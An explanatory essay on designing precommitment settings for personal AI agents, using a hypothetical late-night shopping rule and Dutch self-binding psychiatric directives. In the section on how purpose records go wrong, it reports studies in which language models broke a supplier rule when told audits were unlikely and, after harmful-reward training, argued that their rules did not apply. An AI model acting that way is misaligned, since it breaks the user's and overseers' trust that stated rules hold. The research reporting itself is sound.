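# Designing precommitment settings with exception clauses, expiry dates and periodic review

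## What a precommitment setting contains

Precommitment means restricting one's own later choices. Someone who expects to want a thing, but would rather not act on that wish, puts the thing out of reach or gives another party the power to refuse it. Familiar forms include savings accounts with a penalty for early withdrawal, registers on which gamblers bar themselves from casinos, and programs that block distracting websites. Users can also precommit through personal AI agents, software that shops, books and sends messages on their behalf, by instructing the agent ahead of time to turn down certain requests. A precommitment setting is an instruction of this kind, meant to hold against wishes that the user expects to have later and does not endorse.

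A user writes the rule at setup, and the same user later asks for something it forbids. The user can't foresee every case at setup, so the rule will have gaps. A gap is a case that the wording does not settle, or settles in a way the user at setup would not have wanted. When a request falls into a gap, the agent has to guess what the user at setup meant.

### Why people bind themselves

The standard example of precommitment comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he pleads for release. The order expires once the ship is out of earshot, and the crew then unties him.

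Economists attribute much everyday self-binding to present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to what happens now over everything later. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on how AI systems influence what people want, summarise the typical pattern: people plan to wait while both rewards are distant, then switch to the immediate one as the moment of choice approaches. The usual formula multiplies every later payoff by a single factor, β (beta), which lies between 0 and 1:

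U = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the payoff now, u₁ is the payoff in the next period, and so on. U is the value the person puts on the whole package when choosing. A person with β = 1 has no present bias. Fuller versions also discount each period by a constant factor, which makes people impatient but does not by itself reverse their choices.

Suppose Dana, a hypothetical user, has told her shopping agent to refuse purchases above £50 between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. A late-night purchase brings her enjoyment worth 10 that night and a loss worth 15 the following week, in regret and missed money, and her β is 0.6. At noon both are in the future, so β shrinks both. The purchase is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 15 = −3 to her, and she would rather not buy. At 11 p.m. the enjoyment is immediate and β shrinks only the loss. The purchase is now worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = +1, so she would buy, although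 she has learned nothing new since noon. With these payoffs, she would reverse her choice at any β below two thirds.

At noon, β multiplies every term, so it cannot change the sign of the answer. This is the argument for giving the noon judgement authority over the later one. The noon judgement also shows which purchases the rule should allow. If the enjoyment were worth 20, Dana would want to buy both at noon and at 11 p.m., so blocking the purchase would not help her at either time.

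In one month, Dana attempts eight purchases that her rule forbids. She would regret six and has good reason for the other two. As it stands, the rule blocks all eight, because price and hour do not separate the two groups. Let r be the harm of a purchase she regrets and g the harm of losing one she had good reason to make. The rule then prevents 6r of harm a month and causes 2g, so it is better than no rule only if g is less than 3r. That would easily be true for a pair of shoes, but probably not for a ticket home to a sick parent.

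### Why the agent cannot simply ask

When an ordinary preference is unclear, an agent can ask the user. If Dana has said she likes aisle seats and the only one left is beside the toilets, her answer settles the matter, because the agent is trying to satisfy her present wish. Asking no longer settles the matter while a precommitment setting is in force. If the agent asks at 11:40 p.m. whether the rule covers a £70 pair of headphones, the reply comes from the user in the moment, whose wishes Dana wrote the rule to resist. She may answer in good faith and still give the present-biased answer.

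The agent can sometimes ask the user later. Dana's rule lapses every morning, so the agent can hold a non-urgent purchase and ask her about it after 7 a.m. If a purchase can't wait, or the rule runs around the clock, the agent has only what the user wrote down at setup. This is why a binding rule needs more work at the start than a preference does.

In Dutch psychiatry, a crisis card records what a patient has arranged with relatives and clinicians for a future crisis, and everyone involved signs it. But the patient can drop the card at any moment, and it gives nobody legal grounds to override the patient's resistance. The Dutch government gave this weakness as its reason for proposing a binding instrument, in an explanatory paper available online from its publication service, Officiële bekendmakingen.

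### The parts of a setting

A complete setting has eight parts: the forbidden action, the trigger, the purpose record, the exceptions, the defaults, the expiry date, the review and the terms of change. Most people would write only the first two unprompted.

The forbidden action is what the agent must refuse, in Dana's case a purchase above £50. If she had described it loosely, as "silly spending" for example, the agent would have to judge each purchase while she argued for it. Even with an exact limit, she could still place two £30 orders or take out a £12-a-month subscription. The trigger is the condition that switches the rule on, here the hours from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Without a trigger, the agent would also refuse purchases above £50 during the day, such as a winter coat.

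A purpose record is a short statement, stored where the agent can consult it, of why the user made the rule. Dana's wording fits at least two reasons: she may want to spend less, or to stop buying things on impulse when she is tired. Two £30 orders in one night would defeat the first purpose as much as one £60 order, but a midnight purchase that she has planned for weeks would be consistent with the second. Without the record, an agent has to apply her words literally or make up a reason for them.

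An exception clause is a term stating when the rule does not apply. Dana's setting has none, so she misses two good purchases a month, and each one gives her another reason to abandon the arrangement. A default rule is the term that applies when the user has specified nothing. Dana's rule doesn't specify whether a price of £48 plus £6 delivery counts as above £50. Without a default for this case, the agent may allow such a purchase on Monday and refuse it on Thursday.

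The remaining parts are an expiry date and periodic reviews. The rule stops on its expiry date unless the user renews it. If Dana starts working night shifts, shopping at 3 a.m. becomes as ordinary for her as daytime shopping was, but a rule with no expiry date would keep blocking it. At each review, the agent asks the user whether to keep, change or end the rule. This lets the user correct smaller problems that wouldn't justify letting the whole rule lapse, such as a £50 limit that rising prices have made too strict.

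Terms of change state who can alter the rule, when and how. They need to cover both tightening (forbidding more) and loosening (forbidding less). If Dana can cancel the rule at 11:40 p.m. by typing one sentence, she has only stated a preference, but if she can never cancel it, a mistake at setup becomes permanent. One compromise is to have any loosening take effect only after a delay.

### The Dutch self-binding statement

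A self-binding directive is a document in which a psychiatric patient, while competent to decide, consents to compulsory care during a future crisis, even if they resist at the time. The Netherlands is one of very few countries whose law allows this. An Act published in Staatsblad (2006), the Dutch statute gazette, first let hospitals admit and treat unwilling patients on the basis of such a directive. Since 1 January 2020 the rules have been in the Wvggz, the Dutch law on compulsory mental health care.

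Under Article 4:1 of that law, in the official text from Officiële bekendmakingen, a patient aged sixteen or over draws up the statement together with the clinician responsible for the care. They must describe:

- the circumstances in which clinicians must give compulsory care to prevent serious harm;
- the care, including compulsory care, that clinicians may then give, and its maximum duration;
- the circumstances in which the compulsory care ends;
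- the period for which the statement is valid;
- the relatives and close contacts whom clinicians must reach when the circumstances arise.

A care plan accompanies the statement. An independent doctor or other designated expert certifies that the patient can reasonably weigh their own interests, and the patient, the clinician and the institution's medical director all sign. Article 4:3 lets the patient withdraw the statement or change it before it expires, but only through the procedure used to draft it. A factsheet by Fivoor (2020), a Dutch care provider, calls this "precies dezelfde procedure" (exactly the same procedure), and it applies whether the change tightens or loosens the statement. A patient in crisis therefore cannot cancel the statement, because the doctor would have to certify a capacity that the patient has lost.

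The statement does not take effect automatically in a crisis. According to Fivoor, the responsible clinician reports the need for compulsory care, an independent psychiatrist examines the patient and has the statement available, and the public prosecutor applies to a court. The judge rules within three working days of receiving the application. A consultation draft on Internetconsultatie.nl, *wijziging van de Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg, de Wet zorg en dwang*, would let clinicians begin temporary compulsory care once the prosecutor has applied, without waiting for the ruling.

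Few patients use self-binding statements. *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (Ministerie van VWS, 2024), the health ministry's yearly monitor of the law, records 250 new statements for 2023. Courts authorised compulsory care on the basis of such a statement about three times a month, which was roughly 0.2% of the 15,655 decisions they made that year on care authorisations of all kinds, including refusals.

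Dislike of the idea does not seem to explain the low figure. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) cites a UK survey of people with bipolar disorder in which 69% of 932 respondents favoured a self-binding clause in their own advance directive. Among the 565 who explained their views in free text, 82% were in favour and 12% against. Supporters mostly pointed to their distorted thinking during a crisis, while doubters mostly raised practical problems.

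To look for those problems, Van Melle's team interviewed seven patients, thirteen professionals and one policy expert who had experience with the Dutch law. Many professionals had barely heard of the statements, and they lacked the time to draft them. The slow court procedure also put some of them off. One nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed on the need for speed, but the authorisation still did not arrive within three days.

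Other complaints concerned wording, and these matter more for an AI agent. One patient's statement allowed "a bit of excitement", but even she found it hard to tell normal excitement from hypomania, a mild form of mania. Another patient's sister reported warning signs, but staff who had seen the patient the day before dismissed them, and a few weeks later it was clear that the sister had been right. A psychiatrist worried that the whole plan would no longer apply if the next psychosis looked a little different from the one the patient had planned for, or if the chosen drug was out of stock. One statement asked for immediate medication, but the ward did not learn of it for a week. Several interviewees feared that nobody updated the statements, so a ward might follow wishes the patient no longer held.

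In Germany, which has no explicit law on self-binding, Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, interviewed seventeen patients, relatives and professionals and held a focus group with five researchers. Many of the same hopes came up, above all earlier help and more control for the patient. The researchers worried that a directive records what worked last time, "but this time everything is different", perhaps because of the patient's liver values. They also feared that a doctor might follow the document without reconsidering the treatment. One professional imagined a relative producing the directive during a family quarrel and declaring that it was time to apply it.

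Participants in both countries rarely voiced the objections raised by philosophers and lawyers, such as that a binding directive leaves no room for a change of mind. This offers limited reassurance, because Van Melle and colleagues recruited patients who already had a statement and professionals who worked with them, and Potthoff and colleagues asked people to judge an arrangement they had never used.

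The Dutch list of contents carries over well to an agent's settings, but its justification carries over less well. Potthoff and colleagues describe self-binding as suited to people whose capacity to make decisions about their care comes and goes. A doctor can examine the patient, and a finding of incapacity gives a court a reason to prefer the earlier wish. No doctor would find Dana incapable when she tries to order headphones at 11 p.m., so the case for refusing her rests on her own earlier instruction and the argument from present bias. An agent therefore has weaker grounds for overriding its user than a Dutch court has for overriding a patient, though declining an order is also a far smaller intrusion than medicating someone against their will.

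Dana's rule is easier to apply than a patient's statement because time and price are much clearer triggers than early signs of mania, and the agent can act at once without relying on a file that could go missing between wards. Dana also tests her rule eight times a month, while a patient may go years between crises, so she can find its faults sooner. One patient in the Dutch study said she had improved her statement a little after each illness.

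### How current agents store standing instructions

Current formats are far from this list, as the documentation for one personal agent shows. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* advises users to write lasting instructions as free text in a file called AGENTS.md, which the software loads into the agent's context at the start of every session. It recommends that each instruction cover its scope (what the agent may do), its triggers, its approval gates (what needs a human's consent first) and its escalation rules (when to stop and ask). The format is mainly for granting authority, such as permission to compile a weekly report, and prohibitions go in a section headed "What NOT to do".

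| Part | Dutch self-binding statement | Standing order in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Counterpart: the compulsory care that clinicians may give | "What NOT to do" section |
| Trigger | Required | Required, mainly for starting tasks |
| Purpose record | No separate item; the law fixes the aim of preventing serious harm | No field |
| Exceptions | Circumstances that end the care | Approval gates and escalation rules |
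| Defaults | General law on compulsory care | Shared escalation rules, if the user writes any |
| Expiry date | Required | No field |
| Review | Not among the required contents | Advice to check logs weekly and update orders as needs change |
| Terms of change | Same procedure as drafting | No field |

The escalation rule fits a precommitment setting worst. Stopping to ask the owner is safe for a weekly report, but asking at midnight about Dana's rule leaves the decision to the user in the moment. The closest thing to a time limit is in a sample order for social media posts, where the owner must approve every post for the first 30 days and the agent then has standing approval. Only the supervision changes after 30 days, and the order itself continues indefinitely.

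Other agents may store more than OpenClaw does. OpenClaw's users can also write the missing parts into the file as ordinary sentences, and a scheduled job could prompt a review on a chosen date. Its developers warn that "standing orders without triggers become suggestions". Similarly, an expiry date in free text works only if the agent notices that the date has passed. A sentence forbidding late-night changes does not stop Dana from opening the file at 11:40 p.m. and deleting that sentence.

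## Recording what the rule is for

When a rule doesn't cover a request, the agent has little to go on except the reason for the rule. In some experiments, researchers tell participants that an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean, then ask about different visitors. Someone in brand new shoes breaks only the rule's wording, while someone barefoot with very dirty feet defeats only its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that people weigh both wording and purpose in such cases, and cites earlier work showing that language models' judgements correlate very highly with people's. A reader who knew only the words "no shoes" would have no reason to hesitate over either visitor.

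### A poor record and a useful one

Suppose the agent asks Dana why she wants her rule. She might type "save money" or "I buy things when tired and return them". The table shows how the agent might decide on three purchases she did not foresee.

| Purchase | Wording alone | "Save money" | "I buy things when tired and return them" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A £90 jacket she finds at 11 p.m., on sale from £150 until midnight | Refuse | Unclear: refusing saves £90, buying saves £60 on the usual price | Refuse |
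| A £120 train ticket she chose at lunchtime, telling the agent to buy it when sales open at 11:30 p.m. | Refuse | Unclear: the fare will rise, but staying at home is cheaper | Allow |
| Three £40 shirts, in separate orders at 11 p.m. | Allow | Refuse, but a £6 box of light bulbs costs money too | Refuse |

"Save money" can support almost any decision, because every purchase costs money and every discount saves some. The longer answer links a circumstance (tiredness) to a result (returned goods), and the agent can look for both. The jacket and the shirts fit the pattern, but the train ticket doesn't, because Dana chose it while she was rested.

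Even the better sentence doesn't cover every case. If Dana asks at 11 p.m. for an £85 concert ticket that she cannot return, the agent needs to know what bothers her about the returns. If she dislikes the chore of posting parcels, the ticket is harmless, but if the problem is that she chooses badly when tired, the ticket is worse than the jacket because she would be stuck with it.

### What to ask at setup

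Seven short answers make a fuller record:

| What to record | Question | Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the rule | When did this last go wrong? | "In October I sent back five of the seven things I bought after 10 p.m." |
| Harm to avoid | What was bad about it? | "I choose badly when I'm tired, and sorting out refunds eats up my weekend." |
| Goal served | What would you like to happen instead? | "I buy fewer things and keep them." |
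| Acceptable loss | What would you put up with missing? | "Any sale, and any event I only heard about that night." |
| Example inside the rule | What should the agent certainly refuse? | "A discounted jacket I found at 11 p.m." |
| Example outside the rule | What should it certainly allow? | "A train ticket I chose at lunchtime." |
| Leeway | How far may it depart from your wording? | "Hold doubtful orders until 7 a.m. If one can't wait, go by my reasons." |

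These answers let the agent decide what to do about the concert ticket. Dana's complaint is about choosing badly, so the agent holds the order until morning. If the tickets will sell out overnight, it refuses the order, and she has already accepted that loss. Her rule blocks about two good purchases a month, and without her answer to the question about losses, the agent could take every missed bargain as a sign that the rule had misfired.

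The question about the last occasion comes first because people can describe an evening more easily than a motive, and because the agent can compare the answer with her order history. People with long experience of a problem may need little prompting. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe a patient, P, who wants a self-binding directive. He can list his early warning signs and explain that, without early admission, he gets overconfident and disrupts his life.

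Most people start out vaguer than P. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that checks a user's screen every two seconds against an intention typed at the start of the session. In a pilot, some people typed only "study", so the assistant now asks two follow-up questions, such as which subject and which tools. On a test set of 350 sessions, the answers raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 87.1%. Corrections from users raised it only to 84.5%, even though the test assumed that users corrected every false alarm. With both, accuracy reached 87.8%.

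This is good evidence for asking follow-up questions at setup, but the test was easier than Dana's cases. The team created distractions by splicing in parts of a session spent on another task, so few cases were borderline. The assistant also asked people what they planned to do and how, but never asked why.

In a three-week field study with 22 people, the assistant classified users as off task about 10% of the time, compared with 17% when they had only a periodic reminder of their intention. It nudges people but doesn't block anything, so it can safely learn from their corrections. If Dana's agent learned this way, she could redefine her purpose at midnight by marking each refusal as a mistake.

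### Practices built for a later reader

Armies have long had to instruct people who must act after the plan has failed. Commander's intent is the part of a military order that briefly states what the operation is for. The US Army added it to its doctrine in 1982. According to the Army's 1993 manual, the statement should be concise and guide subordinates even when the plan no longer applies.

A study of four American battalions, published in 2000, tested whether subordinates acted as their commander intended. Each battalion commander issued an order, including a statement of intent, to four company commanders. The company commanders then had to respond to two surprises. In one, they could not complete their task, and in the other, they finished it easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases. Three of those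 matches were coincidences, because the company commander had misread the situation, and in three others the two commanders' decisions differed substantially. That leaves 11 real matches, about a third of the cases.

Officers who matched their commander's intent had referred to the written statement, and those who missed it generally had not. Having served together for longer did not seem to help. Software can ensure the purpose record is consulted by loading it whenever a request involves the rule. Bad drafting is harder to prevent. One brigade commander was proud of a long statement that was mostly instructions to each unit, but he explained his priority much more clearly when a subordinate questioned him aloud. Dana would make the same mistake if she gave her reason as "to stop me spending over £50 at night", which only repeats the rule.

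Software teams write architecture decision records, short notes that explain a technical choice to programmers who join later. In a common format, which the programmer Michael Nygard proposed in 2011, the team describes the context, decision, status and consequences, including unwelcome ones. A team that changes its mind writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded. If Dana's agent did the same, she could not rewrite her reason for the rule at 11:40 p.m. without leaving a record of the change.

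Letters of wishes accompany discretionary trusts, in which trustees decide who receives money and when. The person who sets up the trust explains in the letter what they hope the trustees will use the money for. Trustees take the letter into account, but it doesn't bind them, and they usually keep it confidential. Dana also needs a binding document and a separate explanatory one, though her agent should have much less discretion than a trustee.

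### Whether written reasons improve predictions

Medicine offers the most careful tests of whether such documents work. An advance directive records a patient's treatment wishes in case they become unable to express them, and a relative often has to apply it. Relatives misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to a 2006 review cited in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022).

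The best-known trial had discouraging results. In *Advance directives as acts of communication*, Ditto and colleagues (2001) randomly assigned 401 outpatients aged 65 or over, each with a relative or other decision maker they had chosen, to five groups. In the control group, the decision makers predicted which of four life-sustaining treatments the patient would want in nine imagined illnesses, without seeing a directive. In the other four groups, they first read a directive based either on medical scenarios or on the patient's values, with or without discussing it with the patient. Neither type of directive, with or without discussion, significantly improved accuracy for any illness or treatment.

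The values-based directive is the closest counterpart to a purpose record, so its failure counts against simply adding a statement of values to a rule. Among patients who had never completed a directive before the study, discussion did make both patients and relatives more comfortable and more convinced that the relative understood the patient. A study of couples, *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, likewise found that earlier conversations made partners more confident without clearly making them more accurate. Dana could therefore answer all seven questions and feel well understood even if the agent's guesses were no better than before.

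Other trials of discussion have mostly been weak or negative. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* summarises one in which 30 older women discussed their values with the people who would decide for them. These pairs did not agree significantly more often than 30 control pairs on 27 of 30 imagined decisions. Martins and colleagues had a palliative care doctor lead the discussion and compared 29 pairs with 29 controls. Agreement rose on eight of twelve questions, against three of twelve in the control group, but the differences were not statistically significant.

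More concrete documents have done better in small studies. In *SpezPat*, Koenig, Asendorf and colleagues (2022) gave patients with advanced lung cancer either a standard German directive or one that listed the likely complications of their disease, with treatments to accept or rule out for each. Doctors who read the specific version predicted the patient's choice in 83% of cases, compared with 60% for the standard form. But only 15 of the 31 enrolled patients completed the trial. The test questions also covered common complications of the same disease, so the trial shows that doctors could apply patients' wishes to cases the form had largely foreseen, but provides less evidence about unforeseen ones.

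Vague conditions can lead people to set a rule aside when it applies. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* describes a German review of 477 patients who died in intensive care. Only 13% had a directive, and clinicians set half of those aside because they thought the patient's condition did not match the one described. The medical records suggested that 89% of the patients with directives met the stated conditions.

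For Dana, this favours concrete examples over general aims such as "be sensible with money". She also has the advantage of experience, since she has returned plenty of parcels, whereas most of these patients had never had the illnesses they were asked about.

### How much leeway to grant

Patients rarely want others to follow their instructions to the letter. In *Micromanaging Death*, Hawkins, Ditto and colleagues (2005) questioned 337 older outpatients and the people they had chosen to decide for them. Very few wanted to list specific treatments for doctors to follow without exception. Half of the patients who wanted a directive preferred one that stated only general values or goals, and only 9% thought the person deciding should have no leeway. Patients differed a good deal in how much freedom they wanted to give, though, and their relatives often misjudged this.

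Some directives therefore state explicitly how much leeway the representative has. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* describes one, the Dartmouth Dementia Directive, that grants complete leeway by offering guidance without limiting the representative's authority. That would be a poor choice for Dana. Unlike a patient with late-stage dementia, she will argue with the agent about what her instructions mean, and at midnight she can try to exploit any leeway she has given the agent.

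With leeway, the agent can allow something the wording forbids, such as the train ticket, or refuse something the wording permits, such as the three shirts. A user may want only one of these, so the setup question should cover both. Dana's "go by my reasons" permits both, but she may not have realised that it lets the agent block a £40 order.

If the user leaves the question open, the answer depends partly on the model. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared five language models as judges of 56 rules, with and without an instruction to read each rule broadly or narrowly. Without that instruction, the models read many rules broadly, but whether they leaned broad or narrow varied with the model and the rule. An update to Dana's agent could therefore change how strictly it applies her rule, even if she hasn't changed the wording.

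### Why the record cannot wait

It is better to ask Dana for her reason when she sets the rule than to wait until a gap turns up, even if she is rested by then, because people often misremember their earlier wishes. In 2008 the psychologist Stefanie Sharman and colleagues reported that older adults who had changed their minds about a treatment over a year usually remembered the new choice as their original one.

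Mood seems to contribute. In *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions*, Sharman (2011) put participants into a good or bad mood and asked which treatments they would want in various imagined illnesses. Four weeks later she put them into the same or the opposite mood and asked again. A bad mood at the second session encouraged people to change their decisions and was associated with false memories of the earlier ones. If Dana is fed up after a refusal, she may sincerely recall a looser rule than the one she wrote.

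Reasons can also change while the choice stays the same. *Same, same, but different?* asked older people to rank their priorities for the end of life on two occasions and examined closely how twelve of them explained their rankings. Some kept a choice but argued for it differently, and others changed a choice while giving much the same reasons. Dana's silence about the rule is therefore weak evidence that her reason still holds. The agent should date the record and show it to her at each review.

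### Evidence from AI systems

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether recording a rule's purpose helps an agent, by giving it a user's own rule with and without the reason and comparing how well it handles cases the rule doesn't cover. Developers have nevertheless begun to rely on giving models reasons. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, a document it uses to train its Claude models, which replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. The company kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

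Experiments on this kind of training give mixed results. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on three versions of the same five rules. One version gave no reasons, and another explained only that the constitution assigned the rules. In the third, four of the rules followed from the fifth, which was to favour America. When the researchers rewarded the three resulting models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, all three learned to do so at similar rates. The reasons also made little difference on tests of honesty and misalignment. However, the paper cites a 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues in which explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret those rules as an excuse for breaking them.

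The reasons in the American version had little to do with the boundaries of the rules. Telling a model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on public trust doesn't help it identify which requests are harmful. Dana's reason helps because it distinguishes the jacket from the train ticket.

An experiment with people produced a similar null result. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) asked participants to write explanations of an automated system for its users, following a policy that did or did not state its purpose. Stating the purpose made no detectable difference to how well they complied, but enforcing the policy did. The two experiments are a reason not to expect that explaining a rule will make an agent follow it more firmly. However, they mainly measured whether people or models obeyed a rule, while a purpose record is meant to show what an unclear rule means.

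### How purpose records go wrong

If a form requires a reason, users who have none ready will enter something easy, such as "save money". If the agent suggests a reason, many users will accept it. The agent should first ask about the last time the problem occurred, let the user leave the reason blank, and keep its own suggestions out of the record. It can also check the user's answer against their history. If Dana complains about returns but has kept nearly everything she bought at night, the agent should point this out at setup, while she can still correct the record.

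Some users have several reasons for a rule, and these can conflict. Suppose Dana also wants the rule because shopping keeps her awake, and at midnight she wants to order curtains she has planned for weeks. Her worry about sleep still applies, even though this isn't the kind of tired choice she was worried about. She can rank the two reasons or write a separate rule about sleep. A separate rule is cleaner because each rule then has one purpose.

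If the rules are separate, the agent should check a request against each one individually before considering them together. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared models' verdicts on rules presented singly and in a set of 57. Verdicts shifted significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and models were generally more lenient when they saw the whole set.

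People can also use the reason for a rule to argue against it. At 11:40 p.m. Dana tells the agent that she napped after dinner and isn't tired, so by her own account the rule has no point. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found that some models readily draw such conclusions on their own. In the study, twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a regulation that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the product was available elsewhere for $2,800. When told only about the requirement, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When also told that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied only 34% of the time. Gemma 4 31B fell from 100% to 48%, while five other models still complied every time.

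A purpose, like a fine, gives a model something to weigh against the rule, so Dana should leave sums of money out of her record. If she writes that returns cost her £30 a month, the agent may conclude that buying headphones with free returns is acceptable.

Knowing the rules can even help a model make excuses for breaking them. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for harmful answers. Afterwards, the models trained on a constitution prefaced 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply. One called a shiv "just a small weapon". The original model, given the same rewards but no constitution, did this for only 34%.

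The remedy is to limit which facts can justify following the rule's reason instead of its wording. Dana's agent may depart from her wording because of something it knew before 10 p.m., such as the lunchtime choice of a train ticket. It may not do so because of what she tells it at night about her own state, although it can save her argument for the next review.

Users can borrow some wording from the sample rules for AI systems in *SIGMA* (2026). Under these rules, the system must reject arguments that redefine a rule's terms or allow a violation "just this once". It also can't break a rule because the person affected has consented, as Dana will at midnight. But the sample also requires the system to treat any uncertain action as potentially non-compliant. Dana should leave that line out, because it would resolve almost every gap in her rule against her and make her answer about leeway pointless.

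A good record can also expose private details. Dana might explain that she shops late at night because she has been drinking or has slept badly since her divorce. In OpenClaw, a reason stored among her standing instructions would be in the agent's context even while it wrote to a shop or to her manager. She should record the pattern and leave out its cause, since "I choose badly late at night" is enough to decide every case above. The agent's software should also keep the record in a separate file and open it only to apply or review the rule.

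Choi and colleagues faced a similar problem with screenshots. Their assistant masks sensitive details before it stores an image, discards the original and restricts who can open the stored copies. It keeps users' corrections for only a day. But a purpose record has to last as long as its rule, so the software should delete the record and the rule together.

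## Finding the exceptions worth writing down

Dana's purpose record helps the agent guess well when her settings don't cover a case, but the guess can still be wrong, and at night only the user in the moment is available to correct it. An exception clause removes the need to guess if Dana thinks of the case at setup. If asked "Are there any exceptions?", she would probably mention only the train ticket she bought last week.

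### Why an open question finds so little

People are poor at noticing what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, measured this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might fail to start. One group of college students saw six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. The researchers warned every student that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Each student then divided 100 starting failures among the branches shown.

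Students who noticed the missing branches should have moved those failures to "other". The researchers' later account, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the results, including those of a repeat with professional mechanics:

| Group that saw a shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had noticed | "Other" in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
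| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could see. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, as almost as insensitive as the students. But the mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing share to "other", compared with about a sixth for students who saw the same shortened tree. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

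Dana knows her own life as well as a mechanic knows cars, so she may do better than the students. But an empty box labelled "exceptions" is like a tree with every branch removed except "other". It may also make her too confident in the rule, because in a second study people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. The comparison is loose, since the participants estimated shares and weren't asked to name the missing causes.

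Memory also introduces bias, because people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall it, which psychologists call availability. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience" and expected no flood worse than the last one. The agent should therefore supply the branches itself.

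### Four steps

The procedure starts with facts the agent already has and leaves the guesswork until the end, so Dana spends time only on cases the records can't settle.

**The agent replays the draft rule over Dana's last three months of orders.** At her usual rate, the rule would have blocked about 24 of them. She returned or regretted about 18 of those, so the agent asks only about the other six. One is an insurance payment that the agent made at midnight on the due date. Dana would never have mentioned it, because she doesn't think of insurance as shopping. Replay is good at finding routine cases like this, which people forget because they are dull. It also finds purchases that the rule wrongly allows, such as the three £40 shirts. It misses cases that didn't come up in those three months. The agent has to do it before the rule starts, because afterwards the history will contain refusals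 in place of some purchases.

The agent goes through the coming year's calendar month by month, checking Dana's appointments and the public dates that affect her. In April she will spend two weeks in Tokyo, where the blocked hours of 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. in London run from 6 a.m. to 3 p.m. If the agent keeps London time, the rule will stop her from buying a rail pass at midday but let her shop at midnight. The agent can find this problem only by checking the calendar, because it doesn't show up in her history and nobody would call it an emergency. This method misses events that don't have a date.

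**The agent asks Dana what would make the rule harmful.** It has her imagine that a year has passed and a refusal has done real damage, then explain what happened. It prompts her with headings: health, safety, shelter, travel, work and people who depend on her. She thinks of a boiler that fails in January and of her mother falling ill in another city. Starting from the harm brings out rare events that neither her orders nor her calendar would reveal. It can also lead her to focus on dramatic events and overlook ordinary ones. Slovic and colleagues report that people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, although stroke killed about eleven times as many. Dana might likewise worry about a burglary and forget that she could miss the last train home.

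**A language model can propose borderline cases.** By now the rule has a few draft clauses, but it may not be clear what each one covers. If one covers a cancelled train, does it also cover a train that is three hours late, or one that Dana missed because she stayed for another drink? Dana answers yes or no to each case the model proposes. The earlier steps can't find these cases because the cases arise from the wording of the new clauses.

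A method from content moderation can help the model choose its cases. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model that labels online content according to a written policy, used another model to reword each policy without changing its meaning, then looked for content that received a different label under the new wording. Dana's agent could rewrite "purchases above £50" as "orders totalling more than £50" and replay both versions. An item costing £48 plus £6 delivery would pass under the first wording and fail under the second, so the agent should ask her about it.

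### Obstacle analysis

Software engineers have a more systematic way to work through the harm step, which Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier described in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000). Requirements engineering establishes what a system must do before anyone builds it, and in their view the first statement of a goal is usually too optimistic. The analyst negates the goal and works out which conditions, called obstacles, would make the negation true. The analyst then splits each obstacle into more specific ones until their likelihood and seriousness can be judged, and looks for remedies.

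For Dana, one goal is that no refusal leaves her unable to meet an urgent need. Four things must all be true for this goal to fail:

- the need arises between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m.;
- meeting it costs more than £50;
- it cannot wait until morning;
- she has no other way to get or pay for what she needs.

The agent then divides urgent needs by type and each type by cause. It might list a failed boiler, a burst pipe and a lost key as causes of an urgent need for shelter.

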